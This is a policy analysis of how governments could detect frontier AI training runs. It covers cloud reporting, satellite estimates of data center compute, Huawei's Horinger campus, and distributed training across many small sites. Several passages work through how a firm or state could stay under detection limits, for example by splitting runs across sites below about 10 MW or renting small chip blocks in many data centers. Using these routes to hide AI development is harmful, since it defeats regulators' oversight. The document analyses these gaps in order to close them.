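According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Chinese companies have used data centers in countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to train AI models. The US government has accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centers, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. These customers don't need to hide a training run from a provider that has no duty to refuse or report them.

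In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have closed part of this gap by requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report large training runs by foreigners. The reporting requirement came from an executive order by President Biden that has since been revoked. The identity checks come from an order President Trump signed in 2021 to combat malicious cyber activity, so the department could still pursue them separately. It does not appear to have issued a final rule.

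The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of restricted chips, whereas the export rule of November 2026 applies to the sale of chips to data centers. NDTV Profit reported that the House had passed the bill but the Senate had not, and The Standard reported that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The bank JPMorgan expects that implementing the act could require Asian cloud companies to verify their customers and obtain licences. These requirements would be fairly close to Egan and Heim's scheme, but would apply to Chinese customers instead of large training runs.

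The Cloud Security Act is much weaker. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026, according to the Indian news agency IANS (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. A provider that hosts only a quarter of a training run might see nothing suspicious to report, which is a problem for any system based on suspicion.

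Nvidia's own policy is not to sell to buyers that rent more than half of their AI chips to Chinese firms, NDTV Profit reported. This caps the share of chips a buyer can rent to them, but not the number. Under Nvidia's policy alone, a company with 40,000 H100s could rent 19,000 of them to one Chinese developer, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in under six months at 35 percent utilisation.

The export rule's limit of about 750 H100s applies separately to each data center or linked group. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s in each of thirteen unrelated data centers could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a year. Each data center would stay under the limit if it had no other customers covered by the rule. The developer would have to coordinate a single training run across thirteen distant sites.

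## Finding state-run and in-house data centers

Cloud reporting misses even the largest training run if the developer owns the chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, equal to about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. These companies rent out many of their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so cloud reporting could cover both. But when Google trains a model on its own chips, only Google could report the run.

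Governments own much less of the AI hardware that outsiders know about than companies do. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 percent. These figures would not include a secret government cluster.

A government can require private owners to declare their large clusters, and officials can then compare each declaration with the building, its permits and its electricity supply. Such a rule is harder to apply to the state itself, because the state decides whom it covers. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and New York's definition of a developer seems to leave out government agencies. Even a law without exceptions would require one part of the government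 to enforce it against another, which could classify the project. No domestic law binds a foreign state, which leaves site monitoring as the main quick measure.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's database of AI data centers is the best public example of site monitoring. According to its published methodology, researchers start with leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. A lead may name only a city or county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. Data centers can look like warehouses or factories from above, so the researchers look for a combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and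 a nearby electrical substation.

Permits provide some of the information missing from the images. Data centers in the US normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the permit documents list how many generators there are and the capacity of each. They may also include blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the owner's name. Generator capacity often matches the site's peak power use, but the largest AI sites increasingly have less.

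The researchers then count the cooling units. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system shows roughly how much power the computers can use. Epoch's statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, predicts a unit's capacity from its type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, for which the model predicts a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost the same figure.

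To estimate computing power from cooling, the researchers subtract a small allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting, which leaves the power available to the computers (IT power). They divide this by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. They usually don't know which chips are inside, so they assume the types the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. Finally, they convert the chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch compares chips at 8-bit rather than 16-bit precision, so its figures can differ slightly from those of other analysts.

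The specifications suggest that a cooling system's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch has seen smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, the estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other figure for comparison, the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch had tuned the model on this reference data, so the comparison is a weak test of the model's accuracy on unfamiliar buildings. Epoch's additional analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

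Confusing one kind of equipment with another can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some buildings also have very little visible equipment to count. A standard Amazon data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

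The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements. Its author contributed to Epoch's database, so the study is not separate confirmation that the method works.

### How much compute outsiders have located

Epoch's map of data centers covered roughly 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide as of November 2025, so about 85 percent was missing. According to Epoch's announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the 13 sites it tracked, all in the United States, had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered to customers by then. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* also quoted Epoch as saying that the sites on the map accounted for 15 percent. TechSpot mistakenly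 attributed that share to a "hidden subset" of data centers too obscure to appear on the map.

Coverage has since risen to 26 percent at the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, and to 46 percent by December 3, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch looks for the largest sites first, mostly in the United States, and leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. Its coverage of China is especially thin. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website based on Epoch's data, lists three Chinese sites among 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

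Outsiders can trace more chips to an owner than to a building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, counted in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

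This limit is too high to be reassuring. A million H100-equivalents at 35 percent of peak speed would perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days. The limit may also be wrong, because knowing who owns a chip is different from knowing where it is. Epoch AI works out the largest American owners' holdings from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the companies' spending, without locating individual chips. If a state requisitioned chips from a company on its territory, they would still count as traced.

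### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Epoch's researchers have also used their method on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, which is probably one of China's largest AI data centers (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power.

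A finished building can stand empty, so Epoch AI also looked for signs that the computers were running (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026). One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower, another showed the coloured ghost images that moving fan blades produce, and cars were parked outside one building. On this evidence, three of the four buildings were running by August 2026, with a combined 170 megawatts. The fourth has shown no such signs. Epoch expects it to open in late December, based on a local government announcement that its construction was complete.

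Cottier and Bye then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a wide 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The power estimate looks fairly solid. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch checked it against estimates based on the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts).

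Even a rough estimate can answer the question that matters most to a regulator, which is whether the site could pass the American training threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a reasonable time. At 35 percent utilisation, 81,000 H100-equivalents would reach the threshold in 41 days, and 36,000, the lowest figure in the interval, would reach it in about three months. So the site could pass it in a reasonable time even if Epoch has overestimated its capacity by a factor of two.

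Although Horinger is a good test of measuring a data center, it is a poor test of finding one, because construction began after an official ceremony and Huawei and the local government have published information about the site. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many different users, and satellite images would not distinguish a state training run from the other users' work.

It is also unclear who uses other Chinese sites. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). One of them has about 123,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Another is an 800-megawatt campus under construction for two internet companies, which Tom's Hardware's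 *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* does not name. A foreign government could easily find these buildings without knowing which developer to ask about them.

Caixin Global also reports that internet data services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 megawatts. Analysts could compare such totals with their satellite estimates to see whether they had missed much. But this figure comes from the local statistics bureau, which could stop publishing it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like a customer-identification scheme to know how China uses its compute, but that would cover only rented chips.

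### The limit near 10 megawatts

Horinger is a very large site, and smaller ones are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, as long as nobody is deliberately hiding them. Detection becomes much harder below that size.

A 10-megawatt data center is easier to spot than a smaller one mainly because of its cooling. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where such equipment looks out of place. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals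 and supermarkets. One with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Data centers draw a high, steady load day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Investigators could plausibly check the larger sites one by one. Checking the smaller ones would take far more work, especially since the United States alone has millions of other commercial customers with similar loads.

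The 10-megawatt figure rests largely on one experiment. Joshua Clymer (2025) built a classifier to recognise data centers in satellite images. By Koopmanschap and Barten's account, it found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are too few to establish a limit, since a classifier that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real cut-off could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The success of a nationwide search would also depend on how many ordinary buildings the classifier flagged by mistake.

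The same 10 megawatts can also represent different amounts of compute. The running part of Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, roughly twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume, so 10 megawatts there would support only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* lists Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of IT power, and at that efficiency 10 megawatts would support nearly 12,000. Outsiders therefore have a better chance of finding a Chinese site that uses Huawei chips than one with the same compute that uses recent Nvidia chips. As chips become more efficient, more compute will fit below the 10-megawatt limit.

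### What a developer could train below the limit

An H100 running at 35 percent of its peak speed does about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 33,000 H100s to finish in that time, and a run of 10^25 FLOP about 3,300. The table also shows how the numbers change if the developer takes a year, or uses Huawei chips that need as much power as those at Horinger.

| Training run | H100-equivalents needed | Power with H100s | Power with Huawei chips |
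|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 33,000 | 33 MW | 69 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP in a year | 9,100 | 9 MW | 19 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | 3,300 | 3.3 MW | 7 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP in a year | 910 | 0.9 MW | 1.9 MW |

Satellites should therefore be able to find a site that does 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, but could easily miss one that does 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. A developer can also stay below the detection limit by spreading the computation over more time. Doing 10^26 FLOP in a year with H100s would take slightly less than 10 megawatts. Commercial developers can rarely wait that long, because competitors would release better models in the meantime, but a government with a military project might.

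The power a training run needs also depends on its number format. Epoch believes that most leading developers train at 8-bit precision, at which an H100 does nearly twice as many operations per second as at 16-bit. If the law counts every operation equally, such a developer would need only about half the chips and power in the table. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would still be above the limit, at about 17 megawatts, but the same run over 200 days would be below it.

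The locations of very large data centers are well known, but a training run inside one is hard to notice. At 35 percent utilisation, Colossus 2 could do 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Its owner could fit such a run in among ordinary work without changing the number of cooling towers. Site monitoring shows that the biggest companies could train a model above the threshold at almost any time, but a regulator would need records from inside the company to learn whether they had.

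President Biden's Executive Order 14110 tried to get some of that information by requiring owners to report large computing clusters and their locations. It initially covered clusters in a single data center, joined by fast networks, with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or 50,000 at 8-bit. Both figures are well above the 33,000 in the table, so an owner would not have had to report a cluster that could do 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, although the order's separate rule on training runs would have applied. An owner could also have stayed below the limit by using several sites together.

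The order did not specify a number format. Epoch estimates that Horinger's three running buildings would reach 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision but only about 0.8 × 10^20 at 16-bit, so whether a rule like this one required the campus to report could depend on the format used. It would also depend on whether fast networks link the buildings, which satellite images cannot show. Epoch counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data center whether or not they are networked.

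More recent proposals set much lower limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues that would ban clusters above 10^19 operations per second (about 10,000 H100s) and require a licence above 10^17 (about 100 H100s). Anthony Aguirre's would ban clusters above 10^20 and require a licence above 10^18. MIRI's draft treaty would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Satellite monitoring might just be enough to enforce Miotti's ban, but not any of the licensing or monitoring rules, which would depend on sales records, declarations and informants.

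### Deliberate concealment

These estimates all assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. A state is better placed than a company to hide one because it controls the permits, the utility records and the airspace, and can punish people who talk. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively concealed it, although they expect the larger size to be difficult to hide. They say that their estimates for active concealment are very uncertain and that the subject needs more research.

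A country with its own chip industry would also find it easier to get the hardware without anyone noticing. A project would need about 43,000 of Huawei's 910C chips to do 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026, so that is less than 5 percent of the total. Sales estimates are probably not accurate enough to reveal a diversion of that size.

MIRI's researchers reply that large secret projects leak. A project needs chips from one of a few manufacturers, a building, a power supply and skilled staff, and any of these could attract the attention of an auditor, an intelligence agency or a whistleblower. The researchers expect some chips to escape detection, but they think governments that took the danger seriously would spend heavily on looking for them, and that the threat of sanctions or worse would deter most states from attempting a secret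 project.

This reply is fairly convincing for a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would use about 100 megawatts and probably employ hundreds of people. It is much less convincing for one with about 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and have a lower public profile, so they leave fewer traces. Yet the table shows that a site of this size could do 10^26 FLOP in about a year. A leak is also less likely under an authoritarian government, where a whistleblower takes a far greater risk than in California and may have no safe way to reach a foreign inspector.

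MIRI's case is stronger if fear of being caught is enough to deter a state. A government considering a secret project would not know how good foreign intelligence agencies are, and might decide against it even if the chance of discovery were only one in three. Deterrence works only if discovery has consequences, which is doubtful for a state that has made no promise to declare its data centers. Even if a state has made that promise, a satellite image or a defector's story would usually raise suspicion rather than prove a violation, and without the right to a challenge inspection, other governments would have to decide what to do based on that suspicion.

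## Training spread over many small sites

A developer that wants to avoid detection by satellite could divide one training run among many sites, each smaller than about 10 megawatts, the size at which outsiders start to find them. Until recently this was impractical because the sites would have spent almost all their time waiting for data from one another. Researchers have since found ways to train with much less communication. These methods work, but the largest published run with them over the internet used about 1/200 of the compute in the American threshold.

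### Why chips normally sit close together

A language model consists of a very large number of weights, or parameters. At each training step, the chips read a batch of text, calculate how every weight should change to predict that text better (the gradient), and update the weights. The simplest way to share this work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and reads a different part of the batch. The groups then combine their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way.

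A large run repeats this exchange hundreds of thousands of times. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long such a run would take over home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 million bits per second. Training a model like the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, takes about 235,000 steps. The exchange at each step would take eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

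The biggest models don't fit on one chip, so developers also split each copy across several. They can put successive layers on different chips (pipeline parallelism) or divide the arithmetic inside a layer. Both methods add traffic. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links, with chips in one server exchanging hundreds of gigabytes per second and servers in one cluster exchanging tens. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) says connections between distant sites can be a thousand times slower than those inside a cluster.

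Working in lockstep also means that every machine waits for the slowest one. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Meta owned all the machines, so it could swap in spares and restart from a saved copy. A network of strangers' computers, which may disconnect every few minutes, would make hardly any progress if it had to restart each time.

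### Training with less communication

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, lets the copies drift apart for a while. Every site starts a round with the same weights, trains on its own data for up to 500 steps without contacting anyone, and then calculates how far its weights have moved. The sites average these movements, apply the average to the weights they started from, and begin the next round. If θ is the shared set of weights at the start, R is the number of sites, and θ_r is what site r has at the end of the round, then the average movement is

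Δ = (1/R) × Σ (θ − θ_r)

and, in the simplest version, the next shared set is θ − Δ. With 500 steps in a round, the sites exchange data 500 times less often. They can also make each message smaller by rounding the numbers, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later rounds. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, shrank each message by a factor of more than 146 and sent one every 30 steps, which makes about 4,400 times less traffic than ordinary data parallelism.

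Averaging separately trained copies produces a somewhat worse model than training one copy in lockstep, and the gap grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight reduced model quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single site to produce an equally good model. This is a long extrapolation from eight sites, but if it is roughly right, a compute threshold would overstate the capability of a model trained across very many sites. A 10^26 FLOP run on 10,000 sites would produce a model about as good as one trained with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at a single site.

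Data parallelism also requires every site to hold the entire model. Pluralis Research, a startup, avoids this by using pipeline parallelism over the internet. In its Agora system, each participant holds one of seven slices of the model and compresses its results about a hundredfold before sending them to a participant with the next slice. An ordinary gaming computer can therefore help train a model too large for its memory. However, participants have to send data with every small batch, instead of once every half hour or so.

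### One company with several very large sites

Some companies use these methods to train across several distant sites that they coordinate themselves, while other groups use them to pool many parties' machines without a central coordinator. Kryś and colleagues call the first distributed training and the second decentralised training, although most people use the terms interchangeably. Big AI companies link their sites because they are short of electricity, and it is easier to find a few hundred megawatts in several places than several gigawatts in one.

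Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and about 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre-optic cable join the sites. In 100 days they could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 500 times the American threshold.

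In the study, all 23 sites would train in lockstep instead of using DiLoCo, exchanging gradients after every batch, roughly every five seconds. Epoch wanted each exchange to take less than a quarter of a second, so that communication would add no more than five days to the run. Light would travel the length of the cable in about 24 milliseconds, so distance is not an obstacle. The cable would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

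A run like this would be easy to see. The smallest site, at 300 megawatts, would be about as large as Huawei's entire campus at Horinger and 30 times the size at which satellites start to miss data centers. Epoch also doubts that companies would split a run across sites if they had an alternative, because extra links can fail and every site needs its own permits. It expects them to build single campuses of up to about a gigawatt, and to spread runs over sites of hundreds of megawatts or more only when the runs reach around 10 gigawatts.

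Companies already train across sites on a smaller scale. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, though neither has published the distances. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on two data centers about 1,000 kilometres apart and reached more than 96 percent of the speed of a single site with the same number of chips. In April 2026 Google DeepMind announced a version of DiLoCo that needs less bandwidth between distant data centers and is less disrupted by hardware failures (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*).

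Compute researchers Lennart Heim, who helped write *Governing Through the Cloud*, and Konstantin Pilz think governments can keep track of training spread over many sites. They told the news site Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several locations (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Anyone else would struggle to build large sites secretly and would have to lay a lot of fibre between them, which takes conspicuous construction work.

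The argument about fibre is the weakest. Kryś and colleagues point out that the United States already has a great deal of unused cable in the ground, and low-communication methods reduce how much a developer needs. The argument about ownership is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the sites communicate. When a company links its sites, a regulator can no longer infer the size of the largest possible run from the size of the largest building. A registration rule can deal with this by counting linked sites as one, as the American export rule of November 2026 already does for data centers that serve Chinese customers.

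### Many contributors over the internet

The other group is mostly startups that want to build open models without the big companies. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the most prominent ones had raised about $145 million. Their largest published runs are still small.

| Run | Report | Parameters | Tokens of text | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s |
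| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 contributors at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 older A100s |

The compute figures come from a rule of thumb for models of this type. For each token (a word or part of a word), making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter and working out the gradient takes about four more, so a run uses roughly six times the parameters times the tokens. For Covenant-72B that is 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The run would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach the European threshold of 10^25, and 210 times as much to reach the American threshold of 10^26.

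INTELLECT-1, from the startup Prime Intellect, showed that the basic method works across continents. Thirty organisations and individuals contributed machines in five countries. Each machine trained alone for about 38 minutes, then all of them spent one to seven minutes averaging. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the chips were computing 83 percent of the time when the machines were on three continents, and 96 percent when they were all in the United States. The model was weak. Epoch AI rates it about level with a Chinese coding model that has only 1.5 billion parameters but used a similar amount of compute.

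Covenant-72B is the most impressive run so far. Its organisers launched it on September 12, 2025, according to Templar's *checkpoint one*, and let anyone with suitable hardware join. At least 70 participants did. The network ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for contributing, and a program scored each contribution to keep out copied or useless work. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model got 67.1 percent of the questions right, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text in an ordinary data center. It did worse on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues note that the models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, describes Covenant-72B as a model people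 would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

No published run since then seems to have used more compute. Orion-100B has more parameters, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after about two days to save money (Cruz, *Orion-100B*). It used about 1/700 of the compute of Covenant-72B. The project now running on Covenant's part of the Bittensor network has finished only a 10-billion-parameter model (Dendrite Holdings, *Teutonic-I 10B*). *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* (greyAll) describes the project's next model, which has 110 billion parameters but uses only about 7 billion of them for each token. Training had not started as of August 2026, and even with a trillion tokens of text it would use less than a tenth of Covenant-72B's compute.

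These runs are also among the easiest to observe. INTELLECT-1 had a public dashboard, and anyone can read the record of Covenant-72B's participants on the blockchain. But the law has no obvious developer to hold responsible. Kryś and colleagues worry about networks that nobody could shut down, because the remaining machines would carry on if some dropped out. Pluralis-8B kept training even though it lost machines 607 times in 40 days. However, no network is fully decentralised yet. Pluralis runs the gatekeeper that admits new machines and hosts the saved copies of the model, and Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage at the American company Cloudflare, so a government that wanted to stop either run would have known which company to contact.

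Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores, is easier to spread over many sites. Many machines can work on the problems with a slightly outdated copy of the model, and only a few need to update it. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025 (*INTELLECT-2* (2025)), and by Epoch AI's account the scattered machines did about four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the model seemed to do worse than the one it started from.

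### How far these networks could grow

Epoch's 2025 study, the most careful forecast, finds that the compute used in decentralized projects has grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, while the compute used in the largest ordinary runs has grown about fivefold a year. In December 2025 the largest ordinary runs still used about 1,000 times as much compute as decentralized ones. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch thinks they probably won't do so this decade, because they will run out of contributors first.

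A regulator may have less time than this suggests, because the legal thresholds don't rise as frontier training uses more compute. If decentralized runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level in March 2026, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a year and 10^26 in less than two. The trend has not held since then, as it would imply a run of more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026 and nobody has published one. But a single large project could catch up with the trend.

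Epoch estimates the ceiling from two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. An AI training network of that speed could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which would pass the European threshold but not the American one. Kryś and colleagues warn that the raw speed may not carry over, because simulating proteins and training AI are very different work. The machines in the second network, Bitcoin, are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin pays its participants, as Bittensor does, so it may be the better guide to what people would contribute if the rewards were good. But it is hard to see where rewards on that scale would come from for an open model that anyone can copy.

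Some of Epoch's numbers are inconsistent. Epoch estimates that Covenant's network runs at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data center. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 8 × 10^16, or nearly 4,000 times slower. At that speed, the network would need about four years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Epoch also says that the networks have room for 50 to 5,000 times more training compute, so rapid growth could last three to six years. At 20 times a year, they would reach that limit in one to three years. Neither problem changes the broad conclusion that these networks will probably stay well behind the biggest companies but could pass a fixed legal threshold.

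Import AI (2026) interprets the forecast similarly, and says it would have major policy implications if a much larger group of people could develop fairly capable models. Epoch itself concludes that decentralized training puts a lower limit on which models a government can regulate through large data centers.

In both cases, the developers have little reason to hide. Big companies build where the power is, and startups want publicity for their networks. Compute governance would have more trouble with a single evasive firm or state that owns many modest sites and connects them privately. It could choose reliable hardware and good links, so it would avoid most of the problems that volunteers face. Rahman (2026) simulates such runs in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and finds that developers could cross existing compute thresholds using sites too small to require registration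 under current proposals, although the result is very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Spreading a training run over more buildings makes each building harder to find, but the run still needs at least as many chips, and if anything more, since dispersed training is less efficient. This is the main argument for a chip registry, which would record who owns each AI chip from the factory through every sale. An official looking for a developer with 33,000 H100s, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, would add up the chips registered to each owner, regardless of how many buildings held them.

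A registry would need the same ownership checks as cloud reporting, because an evasive firm could buy through several companies. Chips could also change hands without anyone reporting it, so officials would have to inspect a sample of owners' chips in person or use location checks to confirm where they are. The registry would also start with a large gap, because investigators may be unable to trace about a million of the H100-equivalents already in use. That gap would matter less each year as the old chips wore out and newer ones outperformed them. The registry would still miss chips that a country like China makes for itself, unless that country agreed to share its records.

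It is harder to decide whether a registry should include consumer chips, because registering every gaming computer would be very intrusive. Pluralis-8B shows that people can train a language model on consumer chips, but a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 390 times as much computation. A registry could therefore probably leave these chips out for now and still cover the runs that matter.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. Proposals usually define a reportable cluster by its speed, which is a weak limit on dispersed training because a developer can make up for slow sites by adding more of them or waiting longer. Adding sites doesn't reduce the memory each one needs, because in DiLoCo and similar methods every site has to hold the whole model, plus the two running averages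 per weight that the usual training algorithm needs. At four bytes per number, a model of Covenant-72B's size takes about 860 gigabytes, not counting the memory needed to process text. A cap on memory would therefore cap the size of the model that small sites could train in this way, however many took part.

Pipeline parallelism weakens this remedy because each site holds only a slice of the model. Cruz presents this as the main advantage of Orion-100B, whose contributors each needed only one chip. A memory cap would still make a hidden run harder, because the method has so far produced much smaller runs than DiLoCo has and needs nearly constant communication between sites. The cap would also burden honest users. Running a finished model for customers takes a lot of memory too, so a hospital or small company that bought servers for that purpose might be monitored. As a related control at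 the point of sale, Kryś and colleagues suggest that export rules could give more weight to the speed of a chip's memory and to the equipment that links chips inside a server.

If a memory cap were not enough, *The Closing Window* suggests lowering the size at which monitoring starts, but acknowledges that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could look for traffic from a dispersed training run, though the paper says competent adversaries might defeat this. The paper would leave the remaining cases to intelligence agencies.

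Whistleblowers could also help, but a technician at one small site sees an ordinary room of servers and may not know that it belongs to a larger training run. The engineers who write the training software and keep the sites working together would know, though there may be only a few dozen of them. Legal protection and rewards for informants would have to reach those engineers, which is much easier at a private company than in a secret state project.

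## Self-disclosure and models trained with little compute

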